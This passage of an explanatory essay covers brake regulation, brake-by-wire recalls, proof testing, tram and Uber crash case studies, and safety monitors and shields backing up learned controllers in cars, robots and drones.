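- An electronic malfunction must not apply the brakes against the driver's intentions. Train designers make the opposite choice, because a broken brake pipe stops the train. A car that braked hard by itself on a motorway could cause a crash, so car designers have to keep the brakes working after a fault.

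The parking brake has its own control and must hold a loaded car on a 20 per cent slope with a purely mechanical lock. It must also be able to slow a moving car, but the regulation allows its control to do this by operating the service brake. A driver who pulls the parking-brake switch in an emergency may therefore be sending a request to the computer that has just failed.

The US equivalent is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 135. It counts a regenerative brake as part of the service brake if the pedal activates it automatically, the driver can't switch it off, and it works in every gear position, including neutral. It too requires the ABS to control such a brake, and it sets the same 168-metre limit for a stop after a hydraulic circuit or the power assistance has failed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Supplement 15 to Regulation No. 13-H*, the UN revised its regenerative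 braking rules to match the American ones. The two systems differ mainly in enforcement. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator can order a recall later, whereas under the UN system an authority approves each type before sale.

China replaced its 2008 standard with *GB 21670-2025* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It makes ABS compulsory on passenger cars and adds requirements for testing the functional safety of brake electronics. It also regulates one-pedal driving, in which lifting off the accelerator slows the car to a stop. ChinaEVHome's *Optional One-Pedal Mode, Brake Lights Must Illuminate!* (2025) explains that a car may no longer come to a complete stop this way in its default setting, although drivers can still select a mode that does. This part of the standard applies only from January 2027, according to SlashGear's *Is China Banning One-Pedal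 Driving?*

Chinese regulators were concerned that drivers who rely on strong regeneration may press the brake pedal too late in an emergency. The concern is reasonable, since the Halifax driver's trouble also came from unfamiliarity with a brake. A default that makes drivers use the brake pedal at every junction keeps them in practice, and little recovered energy is lost because pressing the pedal can also trigger regeneration.

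### From pedal to wheel

In an older car, the driver's foot pushes brake fluid directly to the wheels, and a booster multiplies the force. If the booster fails, the driver can still stop the car by pressing much harder. This direct hydraulic link makes blending difficult because the pads start to grip as soon as the driver presses the pedal, and the motor can only add to their braking. To let the motor handle gentle stops by itself, engineers had to separate the pedal from the pads.

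Brake-by-wire does this with valves. In a typical design, the pedal pushes fluid into a small spring-loaded cylinder that imitates the feel of a normal brake. Sensors measure the pedal's movement, and an electric motor drives a piston that pressurises the fluid at the wheels. Electric current keeps the valves between the pedal and the wheels closed. If the power fails, springs open them, and the driver can push fluid to the wheels with the pedal.

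This fallback protects against a loss of power, but it protects less against a computer that keeps running and gives the wrong command. As long as the computer holds the valves closed, pressing the pedal harder changes only a sensor reading. The fallback therefore has the same weakness as a stop layer that acts only after the main controller reports its own fault.

A fully electromechanical brake has no fluid. An electric motor at each wheel turns a screw that presses the pads against the disc, so the driver cannot apply the brakes by foot force alone. Springs could apply them when the power fails, as on the Spencer-Dawson tram, but a car might then stop abruptly in traffic. Designers instead duplicate the power supply, controller and communication network, with each copy serving two wheels.

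UNECE already required this kind of separation where braking depends entirely on stored energy and the driver cannot brake by muscular effort alone. Such a vehicle must have at least two completely independent energy reserves, each with its own transmission, and either must be able to provide secondary braking. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² on all four wheels, and each reserve serves one front wheel and the opposite rear wheel. If one reserve fails, the car can still brake at about 4 m/s², and its braking distance from 100 km/h doubles from 48 to 96 metres, which is well within the limit for secondary braking.

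If both controllers run the same program, though, a programming mistake can disable the brakes on all four wheels at once, so the common-cause calculation from the two circuit breakers at Salem applies here too. Batteries are another weak point because they lose capacity in the cold and as they age. The Council of the EU describes a UN amendment that permits brakes powered purely by stored electrical energy and requires the car's energy management system to display a warning at the start of a trip. China's new standard requires the low-energy warning to work despite temperature and ageing.

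Regulators took several years to accept these brakes. In September 2020, UN experts were already discussing a proposal from European parts suppliers to approve them on heavier vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13*). The amendment for passenger cars passed in November 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H*, 2024). A supplement proposed in December 2025, and since adopted, lets inspectors read live values from electrical brakes during a car's periodic test (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H*, 2025). This is sensible because inspectors can no longer look for leaking fluid or feel for a soft pedal.

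Manufacturers have moved more cautiously than regulators. In January 2025 the German supplier ZF announced a contract to equip nearly five million vehicles with electromechanical brakes on the rear wheels and hydraulic brakes on the front wheels, which provide most of the braking force in a hard stop. It is unclear how many cars with electromechanical brakes on all four wheels had reached customers by late 2026.

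### When the joint fails

Recalls show how blending and brake-by-wire go wrong in service, but not how often, because manufacturers may recall many cars for a defect that affects few of them.

| Recall | Vehicles | Braking left to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Prius and related hybrids, 2010 | About 400,000 worldwide | The intended force, if the driver pressed harder |
| Fisker Ocean, 2024 | 7,745 in the US | Full friction braking, if the driver pressed harder |
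| BMW, Mini and Rolls-Royce models, 2024 | About 1.5 million worldwide | Brakes that met the legal minimum but needed more pedal force |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 N, 2025 | 1,589 in the US | Reduced friction braking |
| Volvo hybrids and electric cars, 2025 | 11,469 in the US | None from the pedal; probably some from the motor |
| Jeep Grand Wagoneer, 2026 | 11,980 in the US | Probably friction brakes without electronic assistance |

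Both of the Prius's brakes worked, but the handover between them was faulty. Toyota's *TMC Recalls 4 Models to Correct ABS Software Program* (2010) explains that when the ABS came on at low speed, the car switched from blended to purely hydraulic braking. The hydraulic brakes then produced less force for the same pedal pressure than the two brakes had together. Drivers noticed this on ice, potholes and bumps, and some thought the brakes had failed for a moment.

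NHTSA's *Investigation* (2010), from the US road safety regulator, counted 1,427 complaints among 133,459 cars. Of these complaints, 62 reported crashes or fires, with 12 injuries and no deaths. The figures don't establish how many crashes the software caused, because they come from owners and the manufacturer, and the publicity around Toyota that winter must have encouraged people to complain. However, a driver who feels the car surge forward near a junction has perhaps a second to respond, and pressing harder to restore the force helps only if the driver does it in time.

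Fourteen years later, the Fisker Ocean had a similar problem, and Fisker knew of one related injury. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-623* (2024), bumps triggered a function called drag torque control, which reduced the motor's braking for 740 milliseconds. The function is meant to keep the motor from locking the wheels on a slippery road, and the software presumably misclassified the bump as a skid. If the example car lost all its motor braking for that long at 54 km/h, and nothing compensated, it would need about 7 metres more to stop.

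The BMW recall concerned a faulty component in a brake-by-wire unit made by Continental. ABC News' *BMW braking system recall of 1.5M cars* reports that the brakes should revert to a safe mode if the component fails. In its American filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-104* (2024), BMW estimated that about 1 per cent of the 266,716 cars listed had the defect and reported no known accidents or injuries. The fallback may have helped prevent accidents, but with so few defective cars, the absence of accidents is weak evidence of how well it works.

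Volvo's fault was far more dangerous because the fallback did not help. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) describes cars coasting downhill in one-pedal mode, or the equivalent mode on hybrids. If the driver did not touch the brake pedal for at least a minute and a half, the software could enter, without warning, a state in which pressing the pedal produced no brake pressure. Volvo had received three reports of accidents, none with injuries.

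Braking with the motor on a long hill normally spares the friction brakes, but in these Volvos it disabled them through software that the two systems shared. If the brakes had been independent, the driver would still have had one of them. The filing doesn't explain why the driver's foot could not push fluid to the wheels, but the likely reason is that the computer was still running and had not detected a fault.

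The mistake was also hard to find because few test routes include a minute and a half of continuous descent without braking, which is 1.25 kilometres at 50 km/h. Volvo received the first report on 13 May 2025, reproduced the fault on 11 June, and warned owners the next day. NHTSA told owners to avoid the conditions for the fault by turning off the regenerative modes until they had installed new software.

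The faulty software had arrived in an over-the-air update meant to fix a problem with rear-view cameras. An engineer who updates anything on a computer shared with the brakes therefore has to retest the brakes, even if the update has nothing to do with braking. BMW's remedy was also faulty in some cars, because some replacement brake units were out of specification, and this led to a second recall of 11,579 cars (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-739* (2024)).

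The other recent cases also involved software. The Ioniq 5 N has a racetrack mode that lets the driver use both pedals at once. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-235*, this could release pressure in the ABS, and a separate error could keep the car accelerating briefly after the driver lifted off the accelerator. On the Jeep, a fault in the brake module could disable both stability control and brake assistance, according to *Loss of electronic stability control & brake assist/fmvss 126 & 135* (2026). Both functions ran on the same computer, although the rules treat them separately.

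### Letting a learned controller choose the split

The software in these recalls used rules that engineers wrote by hand. Researchers have also trained neural networks to choose the split between the two brakes, often by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries different actions and receives a score for each result. The score typically rewards recovered energy and smooth braking. Most published tests were run in simulation, and some on rigs that connect real brake parts to a simulated car. These tests can compare energy savings, but they show little about how a network handles worn pads, a failing sensor or a patch of ice unless the simulation includes them.

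The danger depends on what the network controls. In the safer arrangement, it only proposes a share *r* of the demanded force for the motor, between 0 and 1, and ordinary code outside the network applies the limits:

*M* = min(*rD*, *L*, *P*/*v*, *μN*)

The friction brakes again supply *D* − *M*. Whatever the network outputs, the two forces add up to the driver's demand, provided both brakes deliver what the code commands. In the example stop, the worst constant value is *r* = 0, which wastes the 247 kilojoules (about 0.07 kilowatt-hours) the motor could have recovered.

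A rapidly changing proposal is more dangerous, because friction brakes take time to build up force. If the network cut the motor's share from 4 kN to zero in one step, the total would briefly drop by two-thirds, much as in the Prius. The outer code therefore also has to limit how fast *r* can change. It should calculate the friction force from the motor's measured current, since a faulty motor may not produce the force the code commanded. When a wheel slips, the ABS has to be able to remove the motor's braking without input from the network.

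If the network instead sends a separate force command to each brake, nothing guarantees that the two add up to the demand, and a wrong output can leave the car with too little braking. This extra freedom brings little benefit, since the simple rule with *r* = 1 already recovers as much energy as the limits allow in the example stop. A network might do better by anticipating a traffic light or dividing the force between two motors, but it could do both within the outer limits.

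These limits protect a driver who presses the pedal. In a driverless car or a delivery robot, the demand *D* also comes from software. If a learned driving controller fails to detect a pedestrian and sets *D* to zero, the blending code will work correctly and apply neither brake. The stop layer's command therefore has to bypass both the driving controller and the blending computer. Some cars built for automated driving have two separate units that can each build up pressure in the brake fluid. A stop layer connected to one unit could still brake the car if the other stopped responding, as long as the unresponsive unit could not release that pressure.

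## Keeping the stop layer working and switched on

When the motor does most of an electric car's braking, the friction brakes can deteriorate without the driver noticing. In a gentle stop from 72 km/h, the friction brakes of the 2,000 kg example car do almost nothing until it has slowed to about 10 km/h, and they absorb about 1 per cent of the car's energy. If they have lost half their grip, the driver may find out only during a hard stop, when the battery is full, or after a motor fault.

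The stop layer behind a good learned controller gets even less use. The delivery robot in the earlier cost example would need its stop layer about once a century, so a fault in the layer could easily go undetected for the robot's whole life.

### Rust on brakes that rarely brake

Most brake discs are bare cast iron, which rusts overnight in wet weather. In an ordinary car, the pads scrape off the rust at the next few stops. In a car that slows mainly with its motor, the pads may touch the discs too seldom or too lightly to clean them. The rust then pits the surface, and the pads grip less well.

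German inspection records show how often this happens. New cars in Germany have their first compulsory inspection after three years, and the association of TÜV inspection companies publishes results by model each year. The latest edition covers about 9.7 million inspections up to June 2026 and includes 26 electric models, according to *TÜV-Report 2027* (Kunde, 2026). The table combines brake disc figures from this edition, reported in *Tesla Model Y fällt beim TÜV viermal so oft durch wie der* (Schmidt, 2026), with figures from the previous edition, reported in *TÜV-Report 2026* (TÜV-Verband, 2025) and the trade magazine autoservicepraxis (2025).

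| Cars | Age in years | Share with defective brake discs | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG4 (electric) | 2–3 | 10.3% | 2027 |
| Tesla Model Y (electric) | 2–3 | 3.4% | 2027 |
| Peugeot e-208 (electric) | 2–3 | 2.7% | 2026 |
| Average of all cars | 2–3 | 1.0% | 2027 |
| Average of all cars | 8–9 | 2.9% | 2026 |
| Average of all cars | 12–13 | 3.6% | 2026 |

At its first inspection, the MG4 has defective brake discs almost three times as often as the average 12- or 13-year-old car. Heavy use doesn't explain this, because the MG4s had averaged 37,000 km, 10,000 km less than other cars their age.

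Disuse is only part of the explanation. Padeanu, in *First Chinese Car In Germany's Biggest Reliability Study Finishes Near The Bottom*, reports that the German motoring club ADAC attributes disc corrosion in electric cars to underuse, but also points to large differences between models. Fourteen of the 26 electric models did better than average for their age when defects of every kind were counted. Maintenance also matters. Tesla prescribes no service intervals, so an inspector may be the first person to look at the brakes. Hyundai's warranty requires regular checks, and only 4.2 per cent of its Ioniq 5s failed the first inspection, compared with 18.5 per cent of Model Ys.

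The effect of age is harder to separate. In the 2026 edition, the failure rate of the Tesla Model 3 rose from 13.1 per cent at the first inspection to 21.0 per cent at the second, while that of the Opel Corsa-e fell from 8.4 to 5.0 per cent. The Opel's rate may have fallen because workshops replaced many of the worst parts after the first inspection, although these figures cover all defects and compare different cars.

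The 10.3 per cent figure is the share of owners who were driving with a defect in a safety system that seemed fine in daily use. It is not the brakes' probability of failure on demand, because a car with a corroded disc usually still stops.

Drum brakes are one of several countermeasures carmakers use against rust. Volkswagen fits them to the rear wheels of some electric cars, and Schmidt's *Elektroauto Bremsen* (2026) presents them as a solution. A drum encloses its friction surfaces and keeps most of the water out. However, autoservicepraxis reports that Volkswagen's models develop faults in how the foot brake works early on. It is unclear whether the drums are responsible, but keeping rust off the friction surface does not protect the rest of the brake.

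Other makers coat the discs, or program the car to use its friction brakes for an occasional stop. TÜV-Verband advises drivers to brake hard regularly. A programmed stop is more reliable because nobody has to remember it. A stop layer can do the same by making the robot's last stop of each day, which keeps its brake clean and gives someone a chance to notice if the brake is weak.

### How often to test

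A proof test is a periodic test that reveals hidden faults in a protective system that people rarely use. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of *λ* per year, and a test every *T* years finds all of them. A fault can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore:

PFD ≈ *λT*/2

If a stop layer has 0.02 hidden failures a year, the average probability that it has failed unnoticed is 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.05 with tests every five years. This probability rises between tests, reaching almost 0.10 just before a five-yearly test.

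The earlier bound on system failure is based on the layer's hardware failing on 1 demand in 100, which corresponds to yearly tests. Testing every five years instead raises the bound from 3 to 7 in 100,000. If the designer assumes that the learned controller fails on 1 demand in 10, in line with the process-industry cap, the same change raises the bound from about 2 to 6 in 1,000.

Few tests find every fault. If a test finds only a fraction *c* of them, the rest stay hidden until the machine reaches the end of its life, after *L* years:

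PFD ≈ *cλT*/2 + (1 − *c*)*λL*/2

The table uses the same failure rate and a life of ten years.

| Test interval | Test finds every fault | Test finds 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| One year | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| One month | 0.0008 | 0.021 |
| One day | 0.00003 | 0.020 |

A daily test that misses a fifth of the faults is worse than a yearly test that catches them all. Once tests are monthly, making them more thorough helps far more than running them more often, which adds almost nothing.

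Operators can estimate *λ* from the test results. If an operator tests 200 robots every year and finds four failed layers, *λ* is about 0.02. If the next round finds 12, the rate has tripled, and the operator has to test every four months to keep the average at 0.01. Brakes that rust or wear are likely to show this kind of rise because their failure rate increases with age, whereas the formula assumes a constant rate.

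### What a test has to exercise

On 21 November 2005, the control handle of a Blackpool tram came off in the driver's hand. The driver cut the power by releasing a pedal, then pressed the emergency brake button, but the brake did not respond. Other emergency buttons did not work either, and the tram rolled about 600 metres down a gentle slope until the track levelled out.

*Runaway incidents on Blackpool Transport Services Tramway* (2006), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the emergency brake's failure to a frozen valve. Springs applied the brake, but only once the valve opened to release the air pressure holding it off, so the design was not fully fail-safe. All six emergency buttons on the tram depended on that valve. Freezing fog had lasted all day, and water in the compressed air had turned to ice.

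Drivers were supposed to use the emergency brake each time they changed ends, which would have kept the valve moving. Nobody had trained this driver to do so, and the brake had gone unused all day. After two hours in a heated shed, the brake worked normally, so a test in a warm depot would not have revealed the problem.

The procedure for changing ends was also a good proof test. A light in the cab came on only when the pressure in the brake chambers had dropped below 20 pounds per square inch, and drivers had to wait for it before leaving. The light therefore confirmed that the button, the signal and the valve had all worked, but it did not show how hard the brakes gripped.

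A test of a robot's stop layer should likewise run from the sensor to the wheels. The table lists some common shortcuts and what to do instead.

| Part | Shortcut that can miss a fault | More realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Software sends the trigger a recorded obstacle | A technician puts a real object in front of the robot |
| Trigger | A technician presses the stop button | The trigger acts by itself while the learned controller commands full speed |
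| Power switches | Both switches open together | Each switch opens alone, with the motors under load |
| Brake | A light shows that the command reached the brake | The loaded robot stops on its steepest ramp within the calculated distance |
| Energy source | The battery is full and every supply is on | The brake comes on with every supply disconnected |

The power switches need separate tests because either one alone can stop the motors. If one has welded shut, the robot still passes a test that opens both, and its operator unknowingly relies on the other. Any duplicated part needs separate tests for the same reason.

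A full test takes time and space, so it makes sense to add a shorter one at every start. The delivery robot from the earlier example can apply its brake, push against it with the motors and check that the wheels don't turn. The motors push with only about half the force the brake needs on a ramp, so this test detects a brake that has lost about half its force, but only the full test on the ramp can detect a loss of a third.

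### Birmingham 1907: a known fault

A test is useful only if someone acts on the result. On 1 October 1907, a Birmingham tram driver noticed soon after leaving the depot that the magnetic brake was not working properly, and used the hand brake instead. At a reversing point the driver moved to the other end of the tram, where the magnetic brake worked. At the terminus the driver reported the fault and asked an inspector to meet the tram on the return journey, when it would again be driven from the faulty end.

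The inspector boarded at the top of a hill and tried to control the descent with the magnetic brake as usual. It failed again, and the two of them applied the hand brake too late. The tram overturned at the bottom, killing two people and injuring 17. H. A. Yorke, who held the inquiry for the Board of Trade, blamed the inspector for taking the tram down the hill with a defective brake and experimenting with it on the way.

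The tram also had a hand brake, which the driver had already used successfully that day, but the inspector's experiment left too little time for it to work. It would have been safer to look for the fault on level track, provided the inspector tried the brake from the faulty end. But the tram should not have been carrying passengers by then. If the rules had required the journey to end once a brake fault was reported, the inspector would not have had to decide whether to continue.

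### Gothenburg 1992: a brake released by hand

The automatic brake on a tram in Gothenburg worked, but someone released it. On the morning of 12 March 1992, a damaged overhead wire cut the power to part of a tram line, and the brake stopped the tram on a hill. The tram partly blocked a roundabout, and other trams had to reverse out of the queue behind it.

According to Wikipedia's *1992 Gothenburg tram derailment*, a traffic controller released a tram's brakes by hand from outside. The plan was to let the tram roll 20 to 30 metres downhill to a section where the overhead line still had power. The rules allowed staff to release the brakes of an unpowered tram only after coupling it to another tram or a recovery vehicle.

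The controller expected the brakes to come back on when the tram reached the live wire, but the driver first had to restart the tram from the cab, and a fuse blew when the power returned, which made that impossible. The driver ran through the tram and pulled all four emergency handles. None worked, because releasing the brakes from outside had disabled the emergency brake too. The tram rolled backwards for 1.5 kilometres, reached an estimated 100 km/h and crashed into a crowded stop, killing 13 people and injuring 42.

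A court convicted the traffic controller, who "should have known better". But 13 of the 18 other controllers didn't know the full consequences of releasing the brakes either, and Sweden's accident investigators found that the company had not trained its staff well enough on this type of tram. If most of the people who might use a release don't understand it, the design needs to change as well as the training. The company seems to have agreed, since it removed the outside release that evening.

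A release that works only while someone holds it would probably have prevented the disaster. The tram reached 100 km/h in 1.5 kilometres, so the average gradient must have been at least 1 in 38. On that slope it would have been doing about 13 km/h after 25 metres, when the brakes could still have stopped it within a few metres.

### Tempe 2018: two braking systems in one car

In March 2018 a test car driven by Uber's automated system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever the automated system was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (Fortune, 2018).

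Uber had also limited its own system's braking. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path.

Uber's driving system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator was expected to step in, but the system gave no alert during that second. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the car hit a woman at 39 mph.

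Uber's system limited braking to 7 m/s², although the car could brake harder. By a rough calculation, braking at that limit as soon as the system recognised the emergency, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to act, would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking might have done better because it was a separate system and did not wait for Uber's. The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test* reports that, according to federal investigators, Volvo's system would probably have prevented the death. But Volvo designed it to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph until about a second before impact, so it was at the edge of the system's range. The NTSB's formal finding that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy without fully replacing it is more cautious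 and easier to defend.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system drove. It also let its own system brake as hard as its limits permitted even when it could no longer avoid a collision. The two braking systems could evidently work in the same car, so Uber had no technical need to switch Volvo's off before the crash.

### Why people switch protection off

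The traffic controller in Gothenburg wanted to clear a blocked line, and Uber wanted a car that didn't brake for no reason. Both faced a visible problem, while the danger was still hypothetical.

Operators also come to believe from experience that a bypass is harmless. Suppose the stop layer on the example robot causes one false stop a week, at £50 each. Switching it off saves the operator £2,600 a year, starting immediately. It also raises the expected loss from missed stops by £9,800 a year, but the operator of one robot would expect to see a missed stop only once in a century. The manager of 500 such robots would expect five a year, so a company should not let individual operators decide whether to switch off the stop layer.

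When a fault causes only inconvenience, people can end up working around it instead of repairing it. On Blackpool's trams, a driver who removed the control handle at an angle could knock its shaft out of the braking position. The company had known about this for years and had made special forks for resetting the shaft. Within one week in December 2005, the fault contributed to two more incidents in which trams moved when they should have been standing still or stopping. The company then modified the shaft's cover on the whole fleet.

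The period after a stop is risky because people are trying to get the machine moving again. The handling errors behind the Swiss runaway near Sainte-Croix happened while the driver was troubleshooting. STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 112* (2017) explains that on this type of train, a safety stop emptied the supply line as well as the brake pipe, which was unusual for vehicles of that era. The investigators attributed the driver's errors to a lack of technical knowledge or awareness of the situation, and recommended special training. Preventing a machine from moving off until its stop layer had recovered enough energy for another stop would be safer still.

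### Keeping it switched on

Time spent with the stop layer off adds directly to its probability of failure. If *b* is the fraction of operating time during which someone has disabled it, then:

PFD ≈ *λT*/2 + *b*

With yearly tests and 0.02 hidden failures a year, the first term is 0.01. Leaving the layer off for four days a year adds another 0.011, which more than doubles the total. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, so *b* was 1 during that time.

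The first remedy is to record every bypass, including who made it, why, and when it must end. Engineers can use the records to estimate *b* and to find and correct the false stops that lead people to disable the layer. The machine should make the record itself, because someone in a hurry to clear a road may not fill in a form. On machines that receive software updates, changing the settings should require the same record and a second person's approval, since one engineer can disable the layer on thousands of robots at once.

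Automatic restoration is the next safeguard. A technician may need to release a robot's brake to push it out of a doorway, but the brake should come back on when the technician lets go or a short time limit expires. Restoration must not depend on a restart, a working fuse or the main computer. In the Gothenburg controller it depended on two of these, so the proof test should include releasing the brake and checking that it comes back on.

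A third rule is that the machine must not operate with the layer disabled. Engineers can enforce this by powering the motors through a switch that stays closed only while the stop layer is working. If someone unplugs the layer, the motors lose power and the brake comes on. A technician can still run a wire around the switch, so an inspector has to check for such wires.

Operators will be under more pressure to cheat if this rule leaves a broken machine blocking a road or a hospital corridor, so they need an approved way to move it. For a tram, that means coupling it to a vehicle with working brakes, as Gothenburg's rules already required. For a robot, it could be a trolley, or a separate hand control used with the learned controller disconnected. The hand control would move the robot at walking pace, and only while someone holds the switch.

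## Backing up a controller whose failures cannot be listed

An engineer could have listed the open breaker at Halifax, the faulty winding at Accrington and the wrong mode at Wädenswil as possible failures in advance. A learned controller can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and retraining can replace those failures with new ones. This is the main objection to using brakes as a guide, because it is hard to see how engineers can design a backup for a controller without knowing how it will fail.

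### Listing the failures of a brake

Engineers list failures using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). For each part of a machine, they write down the ways it can fail (its failure modes) and work out what each failure would do to the whole machine. Where the effect is dangerous, they add a countermeasure. The table shows an FMEA for a small brake on a delivery robot. Springs press the brake's pads on, current through a coil pulls them off, and a lever lets a technician release the brake to push the robot by hand.

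| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coil | Open circuit | The brake comes on | None needed for safety |
| Coil wire | Short circuit to the battery | The brake stays off | A second switch on the other side of the coil |
| Switch | Contacts weld shut | The brake stays off | The same second switch, with a separate test for each |
| Spring | Breaks | The brake loses part of its force | Several springs, strong enough with one broken |
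| Pads | Oil on the surface | The brake grips poorly | A regular test on a ramp |
| Release lever | Left in the "push" position | The brake stays off | A lever that works only while someone holds it |

To decide what to fix first, many engineers rate each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. A welded switch might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, because the robot drives normally until it needs the brake. An open coil might score 2 × 4 × 1 = 8. Testing each switch separately makes a weld easier to find, which might cut its score to 9 × 3 × 2 = 54.

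The ratings are rough judgements, and because the method covers failures one at a time, it can miss a single cause that disables two parts, as poor maintenance did at Salem. But the list of failures is manageable because the brake has few parts and each can fail in only a few ways. Fitting new pads also doesn't change the rows for the coil and switches.

### Where the list runs out

A neural network has parts too, but listing them doesn't help. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a small network may have a million of them. Changing one usually has no visible effect, so nearly every row of the table would be blank. When a network mistakes a white trailer for open sky, the mistake comes from how all the weights combine, not from a broken weight.

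Listing the inputs is no better. The number of possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels has about 24,000 digits.

Engineers can still list the kinds of mistakes a network can make. One that looks for obstacles can miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there, put one in the wrong place or report one too late. The list is useful because it shows which mistakes would be dangerous. But nobody can say in advance which images will cause a miss, or how often those images will occur outside the tests. The Cruise taxi's software misjudged a collision after its lidars had detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which probably no list would have included.

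Retraining then undoes much of the work because it can change every weight at once, whereas a brake engineer who changes a part knows which rows of the table to revisit. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that machine learning produces no record of these weight changes that directly helps engineers verify the new version.

### Limiting outcomes instead of causes

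The usual reply is that a stop layer doesn't need a list of the controller's possible failures. A delivery robot may go too fast down a ramp because its software has crashed, it has misjudged the slope, or last night's update changed how it drives. An overspeed trip responds only to wheel speed, so it acts the same way in each case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly concludes that engineers should seek assurance for the whole system, since they can't completely specify or analyse a learned model's behaviour.

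Engineers can still use FMEA on the stop layer itself, which has few enough parts for its failures to be listed. For the controller, they list possible harms rather than their causes. That list is shorter, and it depends mostly on the robot's weight, speed and surroundings, which retraining doesn't change. The list can still be incomplete, particularly if an update teaches the robot to do something new, such as riding in lifts.

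The reply works only if the layer can measure the harm, or something that reliably comes before it. Speed, distance and contact are easy to measure. But a hospital robot that delivers the wrong medicine stays within every limit on speed and force, so no brake will prevent the harm.

The layer's physical model also has to be right. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a train whose shield starts without a value for the track's slope and estimates it during the journey, which reduces the braking distance it has to allow. The train in the Wädenswil example needs about 270 metres to stop from 60 km/h on a 5 per cent slope, so a shield would have to allow that much wherever the track might be that steep. If measurements showed a slope of 1 per cent, 154 metres would be enough. An estimate that was too low would make the shield brake too late, whatever the controller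 was doing.

A perfect model doesn't guarantee safety either. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a filter on robot policies, here neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The filter predicts outcomes with an exact simulator, which no real robot has. It raised the share of safe runs in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one set of 500 runs, it made 122 unsafe runs safe and 7 safe runs unsafe. The share of safe runs rose from 40.4 to 63.4 per cent, which still left more than a third of the runs unsafe.

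The paper's title suggests that this is because a filter that detects a dangerous action still has to choose a safe one. That choice is easy for a machine that can simply stop but harder for a drone, as *Aero-VPA* (2026) shows. A drone with a learned controller flew one mission in each of 36 test worlds. It completed 7 missions without a shield and 20 with the second version of the shield, which could back the drone away from danger. With that version, the drone still crashed on 9 missions, and the shield was in control in 7 of them.

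Some concentration of crashes is natural, because a shield takes over at the most dangerous moments. In a separate set of flights without the shield, the drone crashed on 27 of the 36 missions, so the shield almost certainly prevented far more crashes than it caused. However, the developers had revised the shield on these same missions, so the results probably look better than they would elsewhere. The first version had a rule that limited the drone when the system was uncertain. This rule was active for 18 seconds per mission and made flights run out of time, and the developers switched it off.

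Finally, every command that could cause harm has to pass through the stop layer. A layer that controls only a robot's wheels can't prevent its arm from hitting someone, and one that controls both can't block commands that a maintenance connection sends straight to the motors. Engineers can check for such gaps by tracing every path from the software to something that moves. They can list all of these paths because they are in the hardware and ordinary code around the network.

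### Training changes what the monitor is worth

Even when all these conditions hold, the controller determines which hazards reach the layer. Terrosi and colleagues tested whether training a controller further could make an unchanged safety monitor less useful. They trained a neural network to drive a car in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages, C1 to C5. The monitor, which used no machine learning, compared successive lidar measurements to track objects in front of the car and triggered emergency braking when the distance and relative speed made a collision likely.

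The researchers combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and ran four random variations of each combination, giving 2,400 test scenarios. Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same run with the monitor and let it brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented. The table averages the results over the four traffic levels.

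| Controller | Crashes per km, alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| C2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| C3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| C4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| C5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

C5 crashed 31 per cent less often than C2 without the monitor, but 13 per cent more often with it. The reversal was largest when the researchers doubled the number of other vehicles. C5 then had 26 per cent fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18 per cent more with it. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 per cent below the actual rate of 0.174.

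As a simplified example, suppose the monitor prevents 90 per cent of crashes from easy hazards, such as a parked car straight ahead, but only 20 per cent from hard ones, such as a van cutting in from the side.

| Controller | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Coverage | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| After training, hard hazards unchanged | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
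| After training, more hard hazards | 20 | 30 | 48% | 26 |

In the second row, training has removed most of the easy hazards. Coverage and the number of crashes both fall, so lower coverage is not a problem in itself. The car becomes less safe only when the controller creates more hazards that the monitor handles badly, as in the last row. Something like this must have happened between C2 and C5, perhaps because the controller learned to drive faster in traffic.

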